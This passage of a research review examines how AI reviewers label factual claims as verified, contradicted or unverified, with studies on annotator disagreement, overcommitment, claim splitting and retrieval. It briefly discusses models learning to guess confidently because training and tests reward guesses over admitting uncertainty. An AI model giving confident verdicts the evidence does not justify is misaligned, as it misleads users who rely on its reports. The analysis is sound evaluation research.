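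The overall kappas for FEVER and AVeriTeC don't show how consistently people use "unverified" or "conflicting evidence". A typical sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims would include only about eight labeled "unverified" and six or seven labeled "conflicting evidence", too few to usefully estimate agreement on either label.

Related work suggests that people apply the unverified label less consistently than the other two. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), four people judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for implication and 0.62 for contradiction, but 0.44 for neither. Among the search questions, disagreements between "neutral" and another label were about five times as common as those between "supported" and "refuted".

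The conflicting label may be even less consistent. Xu had two people label 20 AVeriTeC claims using the same written rules. One kept the conflicting label on three claims and the other kept it on two, with none in common. They agreed that the evidence for the other 15 was not conflicting. Xu never completed the larger audit planned as a follow-up. Twenty claims are too few to estimate how often people disagree, but the result is reason for caution about any AI reviewer's score on this label.

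### Should each claim have only one label?

Researchers usually combine several people's judgements into one reference label, and the method can affect the result. Niwa and colleagues let "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough info", because annotators who chose either of those two labels had also supplied evidence. This makes sense if the other annotators missed a page, but it can turn an unverified claim into a verified one if one annotator reads too much into a passage. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of these claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. They received the passage behind the original judgement, so the check didn't test whether the search had missed evidence.

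Other projects use statistics or leave the decision to the researchers. For the search questions, a program called MACE combined the annotators' labels, and the researchers dropped the 5% with the most uncertain results. In *VeriTrail* (2025), an author decided the final label for 19% of the claims, including those without a majority.

Some researchers argue that a single label loses useful information. Xu reports that Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that people still disagree about what a text implies even when researchers collect more judgements and vary the context. They recommended comparing models with the full range of plausible human answers. In 2022, Barbara Plank extended the argument to data collection, model training and evaluation.

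Suppose six out of ten readers think that Paddy Power's remark counts as an apology and four think it doesn't settle the matter. If the collection keeps only the majority label, a reviewer gets no credit for answering either "unverified" or "contradicted". If it keeps all ten judgements, a reviewer that answers "unverified" can get partial credit, and a developer can see that the claim is disputed. This matters most when two reviewers have similar scores, since a few disputed claims could decide which one looks better.

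One argument for giving each claim a single label is that many disagreements are mistakes. *VeriTrail* reexamined its disputed claims and found both annotation errors and reasonable differences in interpretation. Keeping every annotator's answer would preserve those errors. A single label is also easier for a product's users to act on than a split vote.

Researchers need to know why annotators disagree before deciding which disagreements to keep. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between ambiguity in the claim, an annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. Having the same person label a claim twice can reveal lapses. Asking annotators to say when they are unsure can also help. In *VeriTrail*, agreement fell to 0.38, on a scale similar to kappa, for claims where at least one annotator had reported uncertainty. In *Beyond Majority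 Vote* (2026), a second group of people reviews possible errors in medical answers, along with comments from those who flagged them, to separate missed information and wrong labels from real disagreement.

If a claim is ambiguous, annotators can write out each meaning and label it separately. For example, Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that the shop chain Lawson "was first established in 1975". That is right for the Japanese company but wrong for the brand, which began with an American dairy shop in 1939. Labelling both meanings would show why annotators disagreed, which a split vote would not. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* supports this approach, since it found that individual annotators could recognise ambiguity and that ambiguity explained much of their disagreement.

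## Do reviewers say "unverified" when they should?

Reviewers often overcommit, choosing "verified" or "contradicted" when they should say "unverified". In tests from 2025 and 2026, they did this for 9% to 88% of the claims that people had marked as unverified or conflicting, depending on the models, instructions and evidence. They also make the opposite error and abstain, answering "unverified" when the evidence settles the claim.

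The invented reviewer from the earlier examples gave a decided label, meaning verified or contradicted, to 69 of the 300 unverified claims, an overcommitment rate of 23%. It abstained on 79 of the 1,700 claims that the evidence settled, or 4.6%. A developer can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. Neither rate means much alone, because a program that called every claim unverified would never overcommit.

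### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

In *Cherry-pick Override*, the most detailed study of overcommitment, Xu gave language models 285 AVeriTeC claims and the evidence that the original annotators had collected. The models didn't search for evidence themselves, so a poor search couldn't have hidden one side of the evidence from them. They could choose any of four labels. The reference label was "conflicting" for 150 claims, "not enough evidence" for 35, "supported" for 50 and "refuted" for 50.

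The instructions strongly favoured the label "conflicting". They listed four situations for using it, such as when evidence supports one part of a claim and refutes another. They also told the models not to answer "refuted" just because a claim gave a misleading impression, and all three worked examples were labelled "conflicting". Four recent models still judged 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims to be either supported or refuted.

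| Model | Conflicting claims given a decided label | Unverified claims given a decided label | Supported and refuted claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral Small 4 overcommitted least on conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labeled 18% of the supported and refuted claims as conflicting. Its better result on conflicting claims may partly reflect a general tendency to choose that label.

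In a typical example, an older panel of three models checked the claim that "chain migration" lets one person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, nobody can directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.91.

The rates for unverified claims are much less certain, because AVeriTeC's development set contained only 35 such claims. A rate of 20% means seven claims, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36%. All four models overcommitted less on these claims than on conflicting ones. But in a second collection, VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four overcommitted more on unverified claims, and the fourth had the same rate on both kinds. Xu concludes that the models underuse both labels, not only "conflicting". VitaminC-Mixed is weaker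 evidence, because its conflicts came from joining sentences written before and after a Wikipedia edit, so choosing the newer sentence may sometimes have been right.

The instructions made a large difference. When Xu used a neutral version that only named the four labels and briefly explained each, overcommitment on conflicting claims rose to 59–64% for all four models. An intermediate version kept a definition of "conflicting" and the warning about "refuted" but dropped the list of situations and the examples. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did about as well with this version as with the full instructions, but overcommitment rose to 62% for gpt-oss-120b and 47% for Mistral Small 4.

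Xu therefore treats the rates in the table as a lower bound on what a neutral prompt would produce. But some of the rise may reflect AVeriTeC's unusual use of "conflicting", which covers true claims that mislead by omission. One worked example in the full instructions was a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020. The intended answer was "conflicting", because the 2020 part is true but the real figure for 2019 was 21,909. Under the *ElementCheck* definition, the claim would be refuted. A model that sees little more than the label names may be following a different but reasonable convention.

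### Did the models notice the conflict?

Xu tested this by giving each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without the labels or its earlier answer. The model had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had earlier chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported both sides for only 7.5% and 11.6% of the one-sided claims they had labelled correctly, so they weren't answering yes to everything.

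The test didn't work well for the other two models. Xu had decided in advance to rely on it only if a model found both sides in at least 70% of the claims it had itself labelled conflicting, but gpt-oss-120b did so in 56% and Mistral Small 4 in 54%. Even for the two models that passed, the question pointed to the conflict, so the test shows only that they could recognise both sides when asked. They may not have done so when choosing the original label.

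In another experiment, the models first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then chose a label with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of these its list included evidence against the side it chose. The same was true for 23 of the 33 such claims on which Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b, and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4.

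A model can list opposing evidence and still reasonably treat it as too weak to matter. One AVeriTeC claim is that waving the British flag "will result in arrest for breach of the peace". According to the evidence, people can't be arrested for waving the flag, but police in Northern Ireland treat putting up loyalist flags in mixed areas as a public-order matter. The reference label is "conflicting". Two of the three older models answered "refuted", and many people would probably agree with them.

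Nobody has independently confirmed the conflicting labels. When two people tried to apply the label to 20 claims, they never chose it for the same claim (see the discussion of human labels). Separately, one person read the same 20 claims without their evidence and found that nine had no definite truth condition, mostly because they lacked a date or relied on an undefined word such as "secure" or "unfair". If 30 of the 150 conflicting claims should have had a decided label, they could account for up to two-thirds of the 45 on which Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side. Xu therefore presents the rates as disagreement with the dataset's labels and does not estimate how often people would confirm the error.

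The results for open models may also depend on which service hosts them. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the labels differed on 22% of the 279 claims. On the conflicting claims that could be compared, the overcommitment rate was 48% with one service and 39% with the other.

### What lowers overcommitment, and what it costs

Xu tried several remedies on the older panel (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini). Each remedy reduced overcommitment on conflicting claims but also reduced the number of correct answers on claims that the evidence settled.

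| Rule for the panel's label | Conflicting claims given a decided label | Supported and refuted claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any model says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority vote, with decided labels only at an average confidence of 0.90 or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| Majority vote, with a veto after splitting the claim | 10.0% | 65% |
| Both the veto and the confidence threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

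Majority voting sometimes overruled a model that was right. The panel chose a side on 28 conflicting claims that it should have left undecided, and all three votes were available for 27 of them. All three models chose the same side on 14 of these, and on the other 13 the majority outvoted a model that had not chosen a side. Letting any single model stop the panel from choosing a side would prevent those 13 errors, but it would also let one overcautious model block correct labels.

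The panel's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had overcommitted. It averaged 0.90 on the conflicting claims where the panel chose a side and 0.93 on the supported and refuted claims it labelled correctly. Xu also looked at the probability that gpt-oss-120b assigned to the word for its chosen label. This was nearly always close to 1, because the model wrote out its reasoning first and that reasoning had in effect already determined the label.

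For the veto, Xu ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again, independently of the panel, to split each claim into parts and judge the evidence for each part. If any part had mixed evidence, the program changed a decided label to "conflicting". The veto caught 13 of the panel's 28 overcommitments but also flagged 21 of the 100 supported and refuted claims. One was a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported it, but the separate run found mixed evidence for a minor part. When Xu used that run's verdicts instead of the panel's, accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell to 39%.

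Asking the newer models to list the evidence on both sides first lowered overcommitment on conflicting claims to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 39% for gpt-oss-120b, but made no clear difference for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra overcommitted 17 fewer times but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting, which means much of its improvement came from using that label more freely. The improvement for gpt-oss-120b was more convincing because it overcommitted 14 fewer times without wrongly labelling any more claims as conflicting.

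### When the labels are rare

More than half of Xu's claims were conflicting, but such claims are rare in most fact-checking collections. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 1,000 new claims, of which 71.9% were refuted, 22.2% supported, 4.2% "not enough evidence" and 1.7% conflicting. Seven teams entered programs that searched a supplied collection of web pages and labelled each claim. The programs had to run on a single graphics card and average at most a minute per claim, which ruled out the largest models.

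No program scored above 0.1 on either of the two rare labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting". The average scores were 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.28 for "refuted" and 0.22 for "supported". Four of the seven programs scored zero on both rare labels. The test had only 17 conflicting claims, so the highest score for that label, 0.06, corresponds to one correctly labelled claim.

These scores make the labelling look worse than it was, because a correct label counted only if the program had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. This requirement lowered the scores for all four labels. Akhtar and colleagues also ran a human check that avoids this problem. Members of six teams and two volunteers read about 200 samples of evidence the programs had retrieved and chose a label for each based on that evidence.

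The programs had labelled claims as supported or refuted 70% of the time when people judged the evidence insufficient, and 88% of the time when people judged it conflicting. They had answered "not enough evidence" or "conflicting" only 8% of the time when people thought the evidence supported the claim, and 10% when people thought it refuted the claim. The check was small, especially for conflicting evidence, but it suggests that these programs were far more likely to give a verdict the evidence didn't justify than to withhold one it did.

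The labels "not enough evidence" and "conflicting" are rare, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. In this contest, 71.9% of claims are refuted, 4.2% lack enough evidence and 1.7% have conflicting evidence. Refuted claims are therefore about 17 times as common as claims that lack evidence. To maximise accuracy, a program should choose "not enough evidence" over "refuted" only if what it finds is at least 17 times as likely for a claim that lacks evidence as for a refuted one. For "conflicting", the ratio is 42. A program that never uses either label loses at most 5.9 percentage points of accuracy, and some teams did drop them. Akhtar and colleagues note that programs gained an advantage by favouring "refuted".

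Caution also causes more errors than it prevents in such a collection. If Xu's panel had labelled these 1,000 claims with the same error rates as before, labelling a claim "conflicting" whenever any one model did so would have prevented one or two overcommitments on conflicting claims but lost about 100 correct labels on supported and refuted ones.

The mix of labels in AI-written text can be very different from the mix in fact-checkers' claims. On the *LLMpedia* articles by GPT-5 mini, for example, a reviewer that avoided "unverified" would mislabel nearly a third of the claims. Developers who choose a reviewer by its accuracy on fact-checkers' claims may therefore pick one that, on the text they want to check, far too often says "verified" or "contradicted" when it should say "unverified".

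*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) covers a later contest, on claims that combine images and text, and again describes insufficient and conflicting evidence as a fundamental problem.

### When reviewers abstain too often

Unverifiable claims were common in the 2025 SciHal contest, and some models used the "unverifiable" label too much. The organisers collected answers from Scopus AI, the publisher Elsevier's research assistant (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). They used a language model to insert errors into 65% of the claims, and experts then compared every claim with scientific abstracts. The final labels were 39% "entailment", 37% "contradiction" and 24% "unverifiable".

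Schopf and colleagues won the contest with small models trained on its examples, scoring 0.62 on weighted F1, an average of the labels' F1 scores that gives common labels more weight. In the team's own comparison on half of the test data, the best single trained models scored 0.57, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 0.49 and 0.43.

The models that relied on instructions had particularly low precision on "unverifiable", so many of the claims they gave that label should have had a different one. Schopf and colleagues attribute this partly to their prompt, which led the models to insist on explicit support, whereas the annotators sometimes accepted claims that the abstracts only implied. The annotators also treated missing information inconsistently, as described in the comparison of labels above. A model that closely follows a written definition will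 lose points for not sharing these habits, which a trained model can learn from examples.

The experts agreed with each other least often on "unverifiable". Li and colleagues had a second expert label a claim whenever the first expert disagreed with an automatic checker, which happened for about half of the collection. This table scores the first expert's labels against the second expert's, which it treats as correct.

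| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Contradiction | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Unverifiable | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The second expert called 611 of these claims unverifiable, but the first had given 377 of them (62%) a decided label. If a model had done this, it would count as severe overcommitment. The rate would be lower on the whole collection, because the sample contains only claims on which the first expert and the checker disagreed. Even so, disagreement like this makes a reviewer's overcommitment rate hard to interpret unless people have labelled the same claims more than once.

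### What searching changes

A web search should help a reviewer settle claims it would otherwise leave open, but it can also encourage verdicts that the results don't justify. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write 47 news stories with deliberate errors, such as a tennis final on the wrong date. They extracted 697 claims by hand, checked them against reliable sources, and asked GPT-4o to judge each claim with and without Google results.

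| GPT-4o's answer | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Correct, but for a wrong reason | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

Searching increased the number of correct verdicts by 144 and the number of wrong ones by 59. The share of verdicts that were wrong rose from 8.6% to 15.7%, so a user who saw only the verdicts would have less reason to trust them.

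Search helped only with false claims, on which correct assessments rose from 38% to 70%. On true claims, they fell from 87% to 67%. GPT-4o wrongly rejected four of the 165 true claims without search and 24 with it.

Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong assessments to irrelevant search results, 10 to searches that returned nothing, and 27 to faulty reasoning. "Unverified" was probably the right label in the 65 cases where the search failed, so in most of the wrong assessments the model drew a conclusion without enough evidence.

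The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still assessed 74 of them. It was right about 64, but three-quarters of all the claims in the test were false, so a guess of "false" would usually be right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have encouraged guessing. It introduced the search results and then gave an empty list, which the model may have treated as a sign that the claim was false. In ordinary text, where most claims are true, treating an empty search that way would produce many false alarms.

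GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may handle searches that find nothing better. The study also scored answers against the truth, not against the retrieved evidence, so it can't show how many of the 112 remaining abstentions were correct given poor search results and how many came despite enough evidence to decide.

### Why do reviewers overcommit?

The wording of the labels has the most direct support of the proposed explanations. When Xu changed only the instructions, overcommitment on conflicting claims rose by 15 to 38 percentage points. The SciHal results also fit this explanation, since a prompt that demanded explicit support made models choose "unverifiable" more often. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models still chose a side on many conflicting claims even when instructed not to.

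Another possibility is that models have learned to guess. Xu cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and tests reward confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would score better on average only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

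In claim checking, "unverified" can be the right answer, so a reviewer doesn't always lose points by using it. The argument therefore applies mainly to habits that a model may have picked up from other tasks. If the argument is right, models should underuse both "unverified" and "conflicting". Xu found that they do, but didn't test the argument and couldn't observe how the models were trained. A proper test would compare models that were trained under different scoring rules but were otherwise identical. Scoring did affect developers in the AVeriTeC contest, where some teams removed the rare labels from their programs.

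Reviewers may also answer from memory. GPT-4o assessed 55% of the claims in the news study without any search results, so it can give verdicts without evidence. That doesn't show that memory overrides evidence when a reviewer has some. For example, "Face masks cause hypoxia" is well-known misinformation, and a model may have learned to reject it before reading about the exception for some patients with lung disease. Xu didn't compare familiar claims with unfamiliar ones. A more direct test of this explanation would be to remove the passage that settles a claim, since a reviewer that relies on the evidence should then change its label to "unverified".

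## At which step do wrong labels arise?

A wrong label can arise at any of five steps: splitting the text into claims, searching for evidence, choosing passages for the reviewer, judging the claims against those passages, and checking the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues followed 293 claims through the last four. When the evidence was easy to find, most wrong labels arose after the search had succeeded. When the program had to search millions of passages, the right evidence often didn't reach the reviewer, and the reviewer also labeled many claims verified or contradicted when it should have left them unverified.

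### How splitting changes a label

A few missing words can change a label. In this table, the example about France comes from *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), and those about Smith and Miller come from Metropolitansky and Larson. The lighthouse example is again invented.

| Original statement | After splitting | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. | France has a population of 64.5 million. | A source that counts the overseas departments gives a higher figure, so the reviewer answers "contradicted". |
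| On a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations. | John Smith supports government regulations. | The search finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI, so the reviewer answers "contradicted". |
| Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. | Miller has been described as an architect. | The search finds a building designer called Miller, so the reviewer answers "verified". |
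| Ada Penrose designed the Tallow Head lighthouse in 1872. | Ada Penrose designed a lighthouse. Someone designed the Tallow Head lighthouse in 1872. | Two pages support one claim each, so the reviewer verifies both, although Penrose designed a different lighthouse. |

A claim can leave out a detail and still be checked correctly. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, where "the court" can only be the US Supreme Court. They therefore test whether the missing context changes the result of the check, not whether the claim looks complete.

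They compared their splitter, Claimify, with three others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. For each claim, GPT-4o wrote a second version with as much context as possible. The program then searched for evidence for both versions and checked whether each was supported. With Google as the search engine, the two versions got different results for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other splitters' claims. For another 7.9% of Claimify's claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original didn't support the fuller version, as in the Miller example.

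Some of these differences come from the search. In 5.0% of Claimify's cases, support was found only for the fuller version. Any evidence for the fuller version also supports the shorter one, so the search for the shorter claim must have missed it. Context therefore affects which evidence is found as well as how it is judged.

A splitter can also invent or omit information. In a check that used GPT-4o, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, compared with 89.1% for a splitter called DnD. VeriScore's splitter did as well as Claimify on this measure but missed 44% of the checkable pieces of information, while Claimify missed 12%. DnD missed only 8%, but it turned about 80% of the uncheckable pieces into claims. Omissions are easy to overlook because a false statement gets no label if the splitter leaves it out.

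Even a low error rate in extracting claims can affect most long answers. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and the model had missed three others. The error rate was about 4%, but that is an average of more than one error per answer.

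### When finer splitting helps

Splitting a compound claim makes it easier to search for evidence on each part. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. A search for the whole sentence may find evidence only about the stimulus. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the resulting error, in which a model did not split a complex statement and accepted it on partial evidence.

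However, studies disagree about whether splitting claims improves accuracy, as Hu, Long and Wang noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). It seems to help least when a capable model already has the evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. Liu and colleagues tested two large Qwen models on CLEARFACTS, the collection with corrected labels, and both scored lower after splitting. The larger model's F1 fell from 86.2 on whole claims to between 81.1 and 85.9, depending on which of three splitting methods it used. The smaller model's F1 fell from 87.6 to between 81.5 and 83.5.

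One reason is that these programs reject a whole claim if any part fails. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true parts and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of true four-part claims (1 − 0.95⁴). Liu and colleagues found that splitting claims into parts lowered the scores mainly because the reviewer rejected more supported claims.

Splitting every claim into the same fixed parts can lower accuracy much more. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. This lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on FEVER claims from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy recovered to 78.7% when the model checked the evidence against the full claim again before answering. In the ten model and dataset combinations where splitting had lowered accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in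 *The Decomposition Tax*, found a similar benefit in mathematics when later steps could see the original problem.

Splitting a claim also works better when each part has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on rumours from Twitter in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. A model that judged each rumour whole had a macro-F1 of 0.56. When the rumours were split and each part was given its correct label, the score was 0.63 with separate evidence for each part and 0.59 with all the evidence repeated for every part. The score of 0.59 was not clearly better than no splitting. When a model predicted the labels of the parts, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.43 respectively.

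Akhter and colleagues argue that a reviewer does less harm by abstaining on a part than by labelling it wrongly. This is plausible, but their results don't clearly support it. When they used labels from a more cautious program, which abstained on 35% of parts instead of 16%, the final score with matched evidence was slightly lower, at 0.58.

Splitting can also draw attention to the wrong details. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a model checked numerical claims less accurately after dividing them into yes-or-no questions, because some questions led it to side issues. A sensible compromise is to split the text for searching and scoring but show the reviewer the original sentence when it judges each part.

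### Errors after the evidence is found

Pavlíček and colleagues built their program around Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later collection that adds deliberately difficult claims. The program retrieved up to 40 passages for each claim and showed the reviewer at most eight. The reviewer returned a label, an explanation and a judgement on each passage. The program then checked the reply against fixed rules and changed the label to "not enough information" if the reply broke one.

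In the first test, the program searched small collections made from the annotators' evidence. The FEVER collection had 46 passages. A single search gave the reviewer all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The program still mislabeled 78 of the 293 claims, including 56 for which the reviewer had all the evidence.

The most common of these errors was an unnecessary "not enough information" label. The program gave this label to 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the reviewer had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The reviewer abstained on 15 of the 33. It gave verdicts on the other 18, but a program rule overturned them.

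Many of the 15 abstentions came from a strict standard of proof. In five cases, the reviewer didn't infer an answer from a related fact. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and annotators, unlike the reviewer, accepted this as evidence that it wasn't a horror film. In four others, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the reviewer abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't address the event itself. Another four needed a calculation or a judgement, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. The last two used the odd phrase "started living" to mean birth. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed these categories, and nobody independently checked them.

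Some of the abstentions are defensible, even under FEVER's guidelines, because a film can be both science fiction and horror. A developer who wants the reviewer to match the annotators should state which inferences the reviewer may draw. Searching for more evidence wouldn't help, because the reviewer already has the passages the annotators used.

### When program rules overturn the verdict

Developers add rules because a reviewer can give the right label without good evidence. Dey and Collomosse tested three small models on FEVER. The models separated supported claims from the rest with 82% to 89% accuracy, but according to an automatic check, only 48% to 69% of their "supported" labels came with a passage that established the claim.

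The rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' program changed 24 verdicts in the first test:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right label lost | Wrong label corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs a passage that the reviewer marked the same way. | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The reviewer must answer "conflicting" if its passages point both ways, and only then. | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
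| If a claim reports what someone said, a second check must confirm the speaker, the statement and the time. | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

A fourth rule, which requires the evidence for a "supported" verdict to cover the whole claim, had no effect in this test. Together, the rules barely changed accuracy on the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims but lowered it from 71% to 65% on AVeriTeC.

The rule about reported statements did the most harm, partly because any word on a list triggered it. One claim said that Milwaukee County "had declared" its first coronavirus case by a certain date. The word "declared" triggered the rule even though the claim didn't report anyone's words, and the rule then blocked a correct refutation. The program also treated "states" as a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states.

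Another rule detected a mistake but couldn't repair it. A FEVER claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The reviewer found the right passage, which said that the holiday honours those contributions, and correctly concluded that it refuted the claim. It marked the passage as refuting the claim but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the label to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

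The same mismatch occurred in five of the 18 overturned verdicts. In all five, the program would have reached the right label if it had followed the reviewer's judgements on the passages. Only 10 of the 18 verdicts had been right before the rules changed them. Removing every rule would have restored those 10 but also brought back five errors that the rules had corrected.

### Searching a full collection

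In the second test, the same program searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims. For each AVeriTeC claim, it searched an archive of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

| Claims | Accuracy, small collection | Accuracy, full collection | Complete evidence shown, small collection | Complete evidence shown, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
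| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

The two AVeriTeC counts measure accuracy on different forms of evidence. The small collections contained answers written by the annotators, while the full ones contained the pages the annotators had cited. This difference may itself have affected accuracy. At least one cited page was also missing from the archive for 60 of the 99 claims. Missing pages don't explain the whole drop, though, because the number of correct labels also fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive. The program showed the reviewer passages from every cited page for only six of these 39 claims.

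On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came instead from claims marked "not enough information", where the number of correct labels fell from 49 of 65 to 14. The reviewer labelled 48 of the other 51 as supported or refuted, and the program failed to return a valid answer for the remaining three. On the 128 supported and refuted claims, the program gave 101 correct labels with either collection.

The small collections made abstaining too easy. They contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, and the program got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, they included related passages, which led the program to get 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia had pages on all the subjects. A developer who tests a reviewer only on unverified claims without related evidence will therefore overestimate how well it abstains. Some of the 48 decided labels could be right, because FEVER's annotators sometimes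 missed evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check them.

### Why extra searches didn't help

Some claims seem to need several searches. To check whether the founder of a company was born in France, a program may have to find the founder's name, then the birthplace, then the country. Pavlíček and colleagues tried three ways of searching further in the full collections:

| Method | Model calls per claim | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
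|---|---|---|
| The model reads the passages and requests another search if something is missing. | 2.3–2.7 | −2 to +3 |
| The model writes up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up on those still open. | 4.6 | 0 to +1 |
| The model works as an agent and chooses its own searches and passages. | 7.7–10.9 | −5 to +6 |

The ranges cover the three sets of claims, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. In a later run on a more stable server, the first method gained 1 to 4 points, still far less than the 17 to 29 points lost. A single search needed about one model call. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better.

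Part of the agent's problem was choosing which evidence to pass on. In the full collections, it saw complete evidence for 107 claims but passed all of it to the reviewer for only 89. A single search gave the reviewer complete evidence for 115 claims. Further searching can therefore leave the reviewer with less of the evidence it needs, even if the agent has seen that evidence.

A more elaborate method, in which each search depended on the previous answer, did worst. Pavlíček and colleagues ran it only on the small collections, where it lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points. The 9-billion-parameter model often failed to produce a plan or an intermediate answer in the required format, and each failure counted as an error.

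### Different verdicts on the same input

A reviewer can also change its verdict when its input stays the same. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single-search program twice on the small collections. For each claim, the reviewer received the same request in both runs, with settings that should have made its replies repeatable, but it gave a different verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. The number of correct labels fell only from 215 to 212, because some changes fixed errors and others introduced them. In the full collections, 32 verdicts changed and the number of correct labels rose from 151 to 152.

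The cause of the differences between runs is uncertain. The server often reloaded the model, and it reused stored results from earlier requests, which may have affected later replies. When one loaded copy of the model handled both runs of the 714 new claims, each claim got the same reply both times. In another case, though, Pavlíček and colleagues couldn't explain why an earlier run differed from two later ones that matched each other exactly.

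This variation makes small improvements hard to interpret. In a repeat run of the unchanged program on the full collections, accuracy was 4 points higher on FEVER and 5 points lower on FEVER 2.0. A developer who sees a similar gain after changing a prompt may be seeing only the difference between two runs. Repeating the old version a few times first shows roughly how large that difference can be.

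### Do larger models make the same errors?

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten open models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for each of the 293 claims. Annotators had marked 215 of the claims as supported or refuted, but each model's final label was "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of these. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had the fewest such labels, 17, while the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters had 37 and 28. For nine of the ten models, most of these labels came from the model itself rather than from a rule.

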